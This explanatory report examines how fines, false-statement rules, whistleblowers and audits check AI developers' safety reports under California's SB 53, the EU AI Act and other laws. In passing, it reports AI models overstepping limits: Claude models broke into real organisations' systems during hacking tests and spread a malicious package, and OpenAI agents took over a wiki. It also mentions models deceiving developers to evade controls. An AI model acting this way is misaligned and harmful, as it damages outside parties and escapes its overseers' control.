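# Penalties, false-statement liability and whistleblowers as checks on the accuracy of AI companies' reports

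## What AI developers report and how a reported figure can be wrong

The companies that build the most capable AI models report how they trained a model, how it did in safety tests, what risks they see in it and what has gone wrong with it. They used to do this by choice, but since January 1, 2026 a California law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), has required the largest of them to report on such matters. The European Union has its own rules, and proposals in the United States would add mandatory federal questionnaires. Most of the figures are still self-reported, meaning that they come from the company and no outsider has checked them. Scripps News noted in November 2026, in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, that what the public knows about the technology and its risks has come mainly from the companies.

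Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published one such figure, a count of safety incidents, on July 30, 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models were doing hacking exercises on what their instructions described as a closed network, but a misconfiguration had left it open to the internet.

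The figure of three is hard to verify independently because Anthropic held the transcripts, chose which ones to search and decided what counted as an incident. The victims could not have supplied a rival count, since the two that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in an OECD incident database, includes the same three organisations, but its AI-generated summary repeats the figure and is not a second check on it.

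On September 9 the count rose to four. Anthropic explained that the first scan, which used an AI agent to search the transcripts quickly, had missed a set of them. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and it contained an intrusion from January 2026. A much wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts then found no other case "of similar or worse severity", which does not rule out milder ones.

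### What developers report, and to whom

Most reported matter falls under six headings.

- Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. SB 53 applies to a "frontier developer", a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, so a company near the line decides by its own arithmetic whether the law covers it. In the European Union the developer notifies the European Commission when a model passes a lower threshold.
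- Test results cover what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Before it deploys a new or substantially modified model, a "large" frontier developer (one whose yearly revenue, with affiliates, exceeds $500 million) must publish a summary of them in a transparency report, according to the National Law Review. The recipient is the public.
- Risk assessments are the company's judgement of how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. Some companies publish theirs. Large frontier developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment that concerns their own internal use of models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page explains. The bill's digest, which the law firm Sidley reproduces, describes a confidential channel for these summaries.
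- Incidents go to the same state office within 15 days of discovery. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. In Europe, companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI report serious incidents to the relevant authorities, chiefly the Commission's AI Office. The Future of Life Institute (2025) gives the timetable as 2 to 15 days depending on severity, an update every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolution.
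- Security measures include the protection of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, against theft. Companies describe them to the public in their safety frameworks, and signatories of the EU code describe them to the Commission.
- Compliance with the company's own framework is a claim about conduct. A safety framework is the document in which a developer sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level, and SB 53 makes the most advanced developers publish one, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) summarises. "We followed our framework" is then a statement that the company makes about itself, to anyone who reads it.

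A federal agency would join these recipients under the proposals for mandated surveys, which are government questionnaires that a company must answer by law.

Who can catch a mistake in a figure depends partly on who receives it. Rival companies, academics and former employees can all scrutinize a published test score, but only a handful of people in a state office read a confidential summary. That office must review the incident reports it receives, according to the text of the statute at CounselStack, but it can read a report without examining the logs behind it. The statute also lets a developer amend an incident report when it learns more, which is useful in a field where a count can change in six weeks.

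### Five ways a report goes wrong

The clearest case of a wrong figure is a deliberate lie. Suppose a company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations but tells a regulator it used 9 × 10^25, because the true number would make the California law apply. Its engineers have the logs, and someone has calculated the true total, which differs from the number on the form.

A true statement can also mislead. In another hypothetical case, a developer finds that its model refused 98 percent of requests for help with a weapon when tested in English, but only 60 percent in a second round in other languages. It publishes only the first figure, which is accurate but leaves readers with a false belief about how often the model refuses. A law against "misleading" statements probably covers this, but a law against "false" ones may not.

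When a company omits an incident, there is no statement to check for accuracy. In 2026 AI agents from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, took over a small German-language wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI chose not to disclose this until the news agency Reuters made it public, according to a Reuters report published by CNA, *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that neither it nor the wider field yet had a clear standard for reporting misbehaviour of this kind. The lack of a standard is a real difficulty, but it is also convenient for OpenAI. A company that doesn't disclose an incident breaks a reporting law only if the law required disclosure, and California's category of "critical safety incident" is narrow. The National Law Review lists unauthorised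 access to model weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer in order to subvert safety controls. Agents that swap answers on someone else's wiki do not obviously fit any of these.

Anthropic's count of three was an honest error, so far as the published record shows. The company looked, missed something, and corrected itself. Its explanation was also wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' alignment (their disposition to act as intended) because, it said, the models had believed they were inside a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It now thought that the models' reasoning had been biased towards concluding that the internet was simulated, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have made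 such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had written.

The fifth way a reported figure can be wrong is that the company chooses a convenient definition or measuring method. In the same episode, the July count was three incidents or six test runs, because four of the runs attacked the same target. In one incident alone, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran a malicious software package that the model had uploaded. The September figures are four incidents and seven runs, and they leave out a further case that the UK's AI Security Institute found in its own testing of a Claude model. Anthropic gave all of these numbers, so a careful reader could see the choice, but a company could have published only the smallest without making a false statement.

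Readers find it harder to check how a figure was measured. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 that the model was not close to automating AI research. The main evidence was a survey of 16 staff, who judged whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met this threshold. It had already disclosed that five of them at first gave an answer other than the lowest one, and that it had gone back to them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* recounts that one of the five had never directly answered the question, which emerged in Anthropic's correspondence with METR, the outside reviewer. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic had counted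 a missing response as a negative.

The miscount matters less than the survey's answer options. The lowest was "unlikely", which the survey defined as a chance below 50 percent. If all sixteen respondents had put the chance at 40 percent, the summary would still have read "none". METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1 percent or letting respondents enter their own percentage. It agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report and judged the report's own evidence inadequate.

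People who have seen the same data can still disagree because they define terms differently. METR later reviewed Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with access to a private version and other internal material. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had indeed been low, but that those models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. A statement such as "no model has reached our threshold" can therefore be disputed even when nobody has hidden any facts.

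### Sanctions, insiders and audits

Three means of enforcement bear on all this. Sanctions make falsehood costly, insiders can disclose it, and auditors can go and look.

Punishing a company for an inaccurate report requires a false-statement rule, a legal provision that punishes untrue or misleading statements rather than silence or unsafe conduct. Such rules often cover only *material* statements, meaning those important enough that they could influence the recipient's decision. When Anthropic rounded 141,006 runs to "roughly 141,000" in September, the difference of six could not have changed anyone's decision. Reporting no incidents when there had been one could easily change a regulator's decision. It is debatable whether reporting three incidents when there had been four could do so.

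Many of these rules also have a *state-of-mind requirement*, which sets out what the speaker must have known or intended for a false statement to be punishable. The requirement ranges from negligence, where the speaker should have known better, to wilful deceit. A case can therefore depend on when the speaker learned the truth. *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a progress update Anthropic published on August 31, recalled the incidents reported in July. The missed transcripts came to light in August, but the company's later account does not give the day. Recalling the July report was accurate. But if a company in that position had written that there were *only* three incidents, a court applying a rule that requires knowledge would have needed to determine whether anyone there had already read the fourth transcript.

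The usual sanction in this field is a *civil penalty*, money a company pays to the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. SB 53 provides for one, which California's Attorney General enforces (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

An insider is an employee or contractor who knows that a statement is false and tells an authority or the public. Whistleblower laws protect some insiders against retaliation, and which ones are protected depends on the law.

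An *audit* is an examination of a company's records or systems by an outsider, who then reports whether the company's statements are correct. Much outside checking is more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based solely on the company's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. Reviewers who see only a company's own report can test whether its argument is coherent but cannot tell whether the facts in it are right.

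The case for audits is that they can find errors nobody inside a company has noticed, whereas penalties and whistleblowers act mainly on what someone inside knows to be false. If Anthropic had declared in June 2026 that no Claude model had ever broken into a real system during a test, the declaration would have been false, because the first known intrusion dated from January. By Anthropic's account, however, neither it nor the partner that had built the tests knew until late July that the test machines were online. A rule against knowingly false statements would not have applied, and no employee would have known of the intrusion to report it. An outside auditor could have found the evidence in the transcripts.

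The difference is one of degree. A rule that punishes negligence gives a company a reason to check its figures before reporting them, which helps uncover some errors that nobody has noticed. An employee may know that nobody has checked, which is worth reporting. Auditors miss things too, and a scan that overlooked a batch of transcripts when the company ran it could overlook the same batch when auditors run it. Anthropic's own staff found the fourth incident, not an auditor, but they were gathering files for an outsider at the time and might not have gone back to those files so soon otherwise.

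### The order of questions

A reader can save work by asking the following questions about a reported figure in order. If no rule covers the figure, for example, the size of the fine does not matter.

1. What exactly does the figure count, and who did the counting? The unit, the period and the records searched all belong to the answer. If several sources give the same number, they may all have it from the company.
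2. Which false-statement rule covers it? That depends on who received it and in what form. The same sentence may fall under one law in a filing, another in a blog post, and none in an interview.
3. How large is the sanction beside what the company gains from the falsehood, and beside its valuation? A valuation is the price that investors put on the whole company, which is not money that it holds or earns.
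4. How would anyone discover that the figure was false, and then prove it, including whatever state of mind the rule requires?
5. Does anyone inside know the truth, does the law protect that person, and would he or she in fact speak?
6. What would an audit add? If one has already taken place, the reader needs to know what the examiners saw and who could cut their text. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) the examiners had extensive internal data. They could publish their main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative.

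## State penalties for false AI safety statements

California's SB 53 has two rules against false statements, both in one subdivision of the act. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, contains the act's text.

- The *catastrophic-risk rule* binds every frontier developer, large or small. It forbids a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the company's frontier models, or about how the company manages that risk.
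- The *compliance rule* binds only large frontier developers. It forbids the same kind of statement about whether a company has put its own safety framework into practice and complied with it.

A company can break either rule in any statement on the relevant subject, not just in an official filing. The statement could be in a transparency report, a confidential summary for the state, a blog post or an interview. Both rules also cover statements that are accurate but misleading. The developer in the earlier example, which published only its model's refusal rate in English, could therefore be liable if the weapon was of a kind the act covers.

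The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help from the model with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; conduct by the model, without meaningful human oversight, that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The catastrophic-risk rule does not apply to a developer's lies about how its chatbot affects teenagers or how often the chatbot gets facts wrong.

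### The good-faith exception

Neither rule applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. Both conditions must be met, so a sincere but careless statement is not protected. In the last section's hypothetical case, Anthropic sincerely declared that no Claude model had ever broken into a real system during a test. Under SB 53, a court would also ask whether it was reasonable to declare this without searching the transcripts. A company that had searched them and explained how would have a much better defence than one that had not.

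This comes close to a negligence standard, although the act does not use the word. It is stricter than a rule against only knowing falsehoods. How much stricter depends on what a court accepts as reasonable, and safety testing has few settled methods for a court to use as a benchmark. A developer that chose a weak test in good faith can probably find an expert to defend the choice.

The act also does not specify whether the company must prove good faith or the state must prove its absence. To prove its absence, the state would need internal documents that show what the company knew and checked. If the burden were on the company, a developer that kept no record of its checks would struggle to meet it.

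### Who pays and who can sue

Under the penalty clause, now California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company faces a penalty if it fails to publish or send a document that meets the act's requirements, breaks either false-statement rule, fails to report an incident, or doesn't comply with its own framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation.

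Only a large frontier developer can be fined under this clause. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, but the act sets no penalty for it. Whether a frontier developer counts as large depends on its revenue in the preceding calendar year, so a start-up that took in $300 million last year and expects $3 billion this year cannot owe a penalty under SB 53 until January, however powerful its model is. The clause also doesn't provide a separate fine for the executive who made the statement.

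Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which excludes district attorneys, rival companies and deceived customers. The Office of Emergency Services cannot fine anyone, but it may pass incident reports to other state agencies after weighing the risk to trade secrets and security. Having a single enforcer keeps policy consistent and prevents opportunistic lawsuits, but a false statement goes unpenalized under this act if the Attorney General's office is short of staff or has other priorities.

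The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer, or where federal law preempts it. These limits could matter for companies that work closely with the federal government.

### Which figures the rules reach

Training compute determines whether SB 53 applies to a company, but the law does not require the company to report it. A transparency report must give the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and general restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. A false compute figure does not by itself violate either false-statement rule, because a count of arithmetic operations is not a statement about catastrophic risk.

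Understating compute growth can become a violation in context. Suppose a developer's framework promises a new round of tests for weapons-related capabilities whenever training compute grows fourfold. The developer understates the growth, skips the tests and announces that it has followed its framework. The announcement breaks the rule against false statements about compliance, and skipping the tests is a failure to comply with the framework.

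A company that uses a false number to stay outside the law faces a different charge, for failing to produce required documents rather than for the false number itself. The company in the earlier example understated its training compute for this purpose. Its true compute makes it a frontier developer, and if its revenue is high enough, it had to publish a framework, plus a transparency report for each new model. If it released two models in a year and assessed the risks of its internal use every quarter, it failed to produce one framework, two transparency reports and four summaries of those assessments. The Attorney General could seek at most $7 million for these, counting one violation per document.

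A dispute over a compute figure may well be about how the compute was counted. The act counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, so a developer that quotes only the original run can give an accurate figure for that run that is still lower than the total the act counts. California's legislators seem to have recognized that such figures are hard to check. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027 whether to update the act's definitions, and it must consider how far outsiders could verify that a company is covered.

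The rules treat a false revenue figure much as they treat a false compute figure. If a company took in $520 million and told the state $480 million, neither false-statement rule would cover the false figure, because it concerns money. The Attorney General could still sue the company for failing to produce the documents required of a large developer. An investigator could compare the company's claim with its accounts and tax returns, whereas the records of a training run may exist only inside the company.

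Whether the act punishes a wrong incident count depends on which incidents were miscounted. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which the enacted law defines more narrowly than short summaries suggest. Unauthorised access to model weights qualifies only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft of weights that hurts nobody does not trigger the duty. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls qualifies only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. When a developer leaves out an incident that does qualify, the charge is failure to report, and the Attorney General does not need to identify a false statement.

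Only the catastrophic-risk rule could apply to statements about milder incidents, such as Anthropic's July count of three break-ins. The Attorney General could argue that the number of times a model attacks real systems during tests is evidence of how well its developer manages the risk of unsupervised cyberattacks. Anthropic could answer that intrusions which two victims had not noticed are far from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The text supports both readings. Even on the Attorney General's reading, the good-faith exception would probably protect Anthropic, because it had searched its test runs and corrected the count itself. Its defense would be weakest on whether a reasonable search would have included the transcripts that the first scan missed.

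The rules apply most clearly when the figure is itself a safety finding. A made-up refusal rate for requests about biological weapons is clearly a statement about catastrophic risk. The compliance rule clearly covers the statement "We complied with our framework." But each company writes its own framework, and if it makes only a vague promise, such as "appropriate" testing, it can truthfully claim compliance after almost any amount of testing. A developer may also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

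### What counts as one violation

SB 53 caps the penalty at $1 million per violation but does not define a violation, so the maximum total depends on how violations are counted. Suppose a large developer publishes a false refusal rate in a transparency report, repeats it in two blog posts and leaves all three online for 90 days. If the falsehood is one violation, the maximum is $1 million. If each publication is a violation, it is $3 million. If each day that each publication stays online is a separate violation, it is $270 million.

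The wording supports the smaller numbers. The clause punishes a developer that "makes a statement", which suggests that the violation is the act of publishing, however long the statement stays up. A neighbouring chapter of the same code strengthens this reading. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.4*, which enforces rules on labelling AI-generated content, sets a penalty of $5,000 per violation and counts each day as a discrete violation. A company's lawyers would point out that the legislature knew how to write a daily count but left it out of SB 53. The state could reply that SB 53 requires courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes.

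The four punishable failures can also overlap. One false test result might be a false statement, make the transparency report non-compliant and conceal a breach of the framework. SB 53 does not settle whether that makes one violation or three. It also does not define "materially" or "misleading", or list factors for judging severity. The act caps the penalty for each violation, but readers cannot use it to work out the total penalty for a particular lie.

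### How the maximum fell from $10 million to $1 million

Some published summaries of SB 53 still give a maximum penalty of $10 million, a figure from a draft of the bill. The early July 2025 version left the penalty amounts blank. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing, proposed a scale based on what the company knew and how much danger it had created. By September, a single cap had replaced the scale.

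| Violation | Maximum in the July 2025 proposal | Maximum in the enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, no material danger | $10,000, with 30 days to correct a first violation | $1 million |
| Knowing, no material danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Unknowing, with material danger | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing, with material danger, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

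"Material danger" here means a material risk of death, serious physical injury or a catastrophic risk. The July proposal's $10 million maximum applied only to a company that knowingly created such a danger and had done so before. For most false statements, the enacted maximum is higher than the proposed one. A company that knowingly lied about its compliance, without putting anyone in danger, would have faced at most $100,000 under the proposal and now faces up to $1 million. The final bill lowered the maximum penalty for the worst offenders and added a good-faith exception for honest mistakes.

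The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), presents the lower maximum as one of several concessions to the bill's opponents. Other concessions raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and shortened the list of reportable incidents. The July text would also have made public the risk assessments of a company's internal use of its models, but these became confidential summaries for the state.

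Despite the concessions, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that $1 million was excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They asked for at least 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for enforcement to focus on material failures. The enacted law has no such grace period. The complaint is weak for false statements, since the rules already require materiality and excuse reasonable mistakes made in good faith. It is stronger for late documents and late incident reports, where the act offers no comparable excuse and only the reference to severity protects a company from a heavy fine.

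The legislature kept the rule against false statements about compliance, but the same round of amendments removed a duty to undergo audits that would have tested those statements. Under the July proposal, large developers would have had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 to check whether they had substantially complied with their own safety protocols (the draft's name for frameworks). Auditors would have had access to all the materials they reasonably needed, and would have had to point out any passage too unclear for anyone to judge compliance, which would have exposed the vague promises described above.

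California had earlier considered penalties that rose with the cost of training a model. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have set maximum penalties of 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train a model, and 30 percent for repeat offences. For a model trained with $200 million of computing, the maximums would have been $20 million and $60 million. Those penalties were for models that caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, so they are not directly comparable to a fine for a false report. But they show that the state had an alternative to a flat cap, under which a developer that spends ten times as much on its next model still faces the same maximum of $1 million per violation.

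### New York and Illinois

New York also reduced the penalties in its Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act). The version the legislature first passed in 2025 set maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation of its transparency requirements and $30 million for repeat violations, according to the California committee. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Her office announced that the state's Attorney General would be able to sue large developers for failing to submit required reports or making false statements, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. New York's maximum for a repeat violation would be three times California's, which is the same for first and repeat violations.

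Illinois enacted its own law, SB 315, in July 2026, and this one requires companies to undergo audits. Anyone who relies on a figure reported under the New York or Illinois law should check the final text for the word "knowingly" and for a good-faith exception before considering the size of the fine. A company that claimed a clean record without checking can be liable under SB 53, but not under a law that prohibits only knowing falsehoods.

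### The Unfair Competition Law

California also has a much older and more general law, the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, with no overall cap. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) shows that the state relied on this law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. The suit seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

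The law has several advantages for a prosecutor. It has no compute or revenue threshold, so it can apply to the smaller developers that have duties under SB 53 but do not face its fines. The statement does not have to concern a catastrophe. The state does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, only that the public was likely to be deceived. SB 53 does not displace this law, because its duties add to those under other laws and do not limit existing remedies.

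The maximum penalty per violation is $2,500 under the Unfair Competition Law and $1 million under SB 53, so 400 violations of the first law carry the same maximum as one violation of the second. Courts have counted far more than 400. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), which concerned misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, a surgical implant, the trial judge counted each communication that carried the misleading message. He found 275,195 violations of the Unfair Competition Law and the related False Advertising Law and imposed $1,250 for each, half the maximum, for a total of about $344 million. The California Court of Appeal struck out the penalties for spoken marketing because the state had not proved what the company's representatives said. It upheld the remaining penalties, roughly $302 million, and rejected the company's argument that the amount was unconstitutionally excessive.

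If a court counted AI safety reports in the same way, misreporting a model's refusal rate to 50,000 Californian readers could bring a penalty of up to $125 million, compared with a maximum of $2,500 if the court counted the report as one publication. No rule determines in advance which method a court would use. Johnson & Johnson's brochures promoted a product to doctors and patients who would decide whether to use it, whereas many readers of a model's risk report are journalists, researchers and officials. A judge might count only the readers who are customers, or decide that the report is too unlike marketing for each copy to count separately.

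This law is poorly suited to punishing a false statement in a confidential summary, because only a handful of people in one state office read the summary and the public can't be deceived by a document it never sees. Penalties counted per communication would come to almost nothing. SB 53 is stronger in this case, since it allows a penalty of up to $1 million for a false statement to a single reader. SB 53 may be the weaker of the two for a widely published falsehood. The ruling on spoken marketing also suggests that a claim made in an unrecorded briefing is much harder to penalise than the same claim in a published report.

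The penalty clause of California's False Advertising Law, *Business and Professions Code section 17536*, requires a penalty for every violation but sets only a maximum of $2,500 for each. The court must consider the relevant circumstances when it chooses the amount, so a judge who finds a very large number of violations can set a low penalty for each one.

That clause also lets district attorneys, county counsel and city attorneys sue, and local prosecutors can seek penalties under the Unfair Competition Law, within limits. It is less clear whether they could use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce SB 53. A business practice is "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks some other law, so a local prosecutor could sue over a breach of SB 53 and ask for $2,500 per violation. The company would reply that SB 53 lets only the Attorney General sue for penalties. The prosecutor would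 answer that this restriction covers only the penalty in SB 53, and that SB 53 preserves remedies under existing law. The prosecutor's reading seems slightly better, because the restriction refers to "a civil penalty described in this section".

Private organisations can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, though not for penalties. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under this law. As its title indicates, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks a court order.

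## European Union fines for incorrect or misleading information

The European Union's AI Act ties the maximum fine for a false report to the size of the company, whereas California's SB 53 sets the same cap for every large developer. Under *Article 101* of the Act, the European Commission may fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover (total sales) in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and other companies can build products on it. Its provider is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. The €15 million figure matters only for providers with sales below €500 million, because 3 percent of any larger amount is more than €15 million.

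### What Article 101 punishes

The Commission can fine a provider on four grounds:

- It broke the Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- It failed to comply with a request for documents or information, or supplied "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".
- It failed to take a measure that the Commission had requested, such as reducing a risk.
- It refused the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

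In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. It can therefore fine a company that believed its own figure but should have checked it. SB 53's good-faith exception has much the same effect, but Article 101 makes clear that the Commission must establish negligence.

The word "incomplete" covers omissions. If the Commission asks a company to list every case in which a model broke into an outside system, and the company lists three of the four, the answer is incomplete even though each entry is accurate.

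Article 101 also covers more subjects than SB 53, because the information does not have to concern a catastrophe. It can concern training compute, for example. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The company in the earlier example, which falsely reported only 9 × 10^25 operations, would not escape the EU's stricter duties by lying, but it could still be fined for the incorrect answer. Article 101 does not require the error to be material. A rounded number could strictly speaking be incorrect, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate and could hardly justify one for rounding.

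The rule is narrower than California's in one important way, because it covers only information supplied to the Commission and not false claims in a blog post or an interview. It is unclear whether the rule covers information that the Commission did not formally request. The words about incorrect information directly follow the words about requests, so they may apply only to replies. On the broader reading, the rule would cover anything a provider sends to the Commission.

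Much of the contact between the European Commission and AI providers is informal. The Commission calls technical talks with providers a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. If the fines for false information cover only replies to formal requests, a false answer in such a talk might go unpunished, and the Commission would have to treat a false incident report as a breach of the duty to report incidents. An official who wants to rely on a figure from an informal talk would do well to ask for it again in a formal request.

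### The separate 1 percent limit

Article 99(5), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 99*, sets a lower maximum fine of 1 percent of turnover or €7.5 million for false answers to national authorities and to notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain high-risk products. Some online summaries apply this limit to model providers, but model providers answer to the Commission. *EU AI Act unpacked #11*, by the law firm Freshfields, sets out the two regimes separately.

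The 1 percent limit can still apply to a company that makes models. The Act distinguishes a model from an AI *system*, which is a finished product built on a model, such as a chatbot. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office also supervises some systems, including those whose maker built the underlying model. For false answers to the AI Office about these systems, *Article 75c* refers to the limits in Article 99(5).

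| Who asks | What the question concerns | Maximum fine (whichever is higher) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, through its AI Office | A general-purpose model | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Office | An AI system under its supervision | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |
| National authority or notified body | An AI system | 1% of turnover or €7.5 million |

For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million in the first row and €200 million in the others. If such a company misstates the refusal rate of the model itself, the higher maximum applies. If it misstates the rate of a chatbot that adds its own filters to the model, its lawyers will argue for the lower one.

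### From a question to a fine

A formal case would normally begin with a request for information. The European Commission's *Article 91* requires the request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information needed, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider "shall supply" the information. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they write.

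A precise request from the Commission makes a later case easier to prove. If a company answers that it had three incidents between January and July, anyone who finds a fourth has shown that the answer was wrong, whereas a vague published claim that incidents are "rare" is hard to test. The company still searches its own records and chooses what to send, which weakens this check.

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also allows such an evaluation to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules adopted in July 2026, allows access to source code, model weights and the computers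 that host the model, including every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging that would show what the evaluators did.

With such access, evaluators could repeat a test and catch a made-up refusal rate. They could not count past break-ins or work out training compute by running the model, because that evidence is in transcripts and training logs. The Commission can request those records under Article 91, but neither article lets it search a model provider's offices for them. Mondaq describes interviews and inspections of premises as powers the AI Office has over AI *systems*.

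Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous channel through which whistleblowers can alert the Commission, and a complaints channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies test the model for their own purposes and may notice when it does not behave as its documentation says. They are much less likely to know about an incident in the provider's laboratory.

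Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. The provider gets at least 21 days to reply in up to 50 pages, not counting annexes. It also gets access to the evidence, with protection for other parties' secrets. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading. The Commission can reopen a closed case if it later learns that it relied on misleading information. The provider can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

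The size of the fine depends on the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement. The Commission must also consider proportionality and any commitments the provider has made, including those in a code of practice. Freshfields notes that these factors are less detailed than those for AI systems, which makes the fines somewhat harder to predict. For example, Article 101 does not specify how much the fine falls if a company corrects its own mistake, or how much it rises if a false statement was deliberate rather than careless.

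Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for enforcement. The report recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to fine model providers took effect on August 2, 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies had received them, so the date Mondaq gives, August 29, must be too late. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president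 for technological sovereignty, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received questions on safety, and about 20 received questions on copyright and training data (TVN24, *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*).

The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which could suggest that answering was optional. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, although it can be fined for an incorrect or misleading reply. Article 91, which covers requests about AI models, does not treat simple requests separately and requires the provider to answer.

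On September 11 a Commission spokesman called the Act "fully enforced" and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). For a company that depends on European customers, such an order could cost more than a fine. In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients of the requests. Some outlets, including Punto Informatico in *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, called the requests an investigation. Virkkunen was more cautious, saying in November that information requests always come first and that the Commission could also open investigations.

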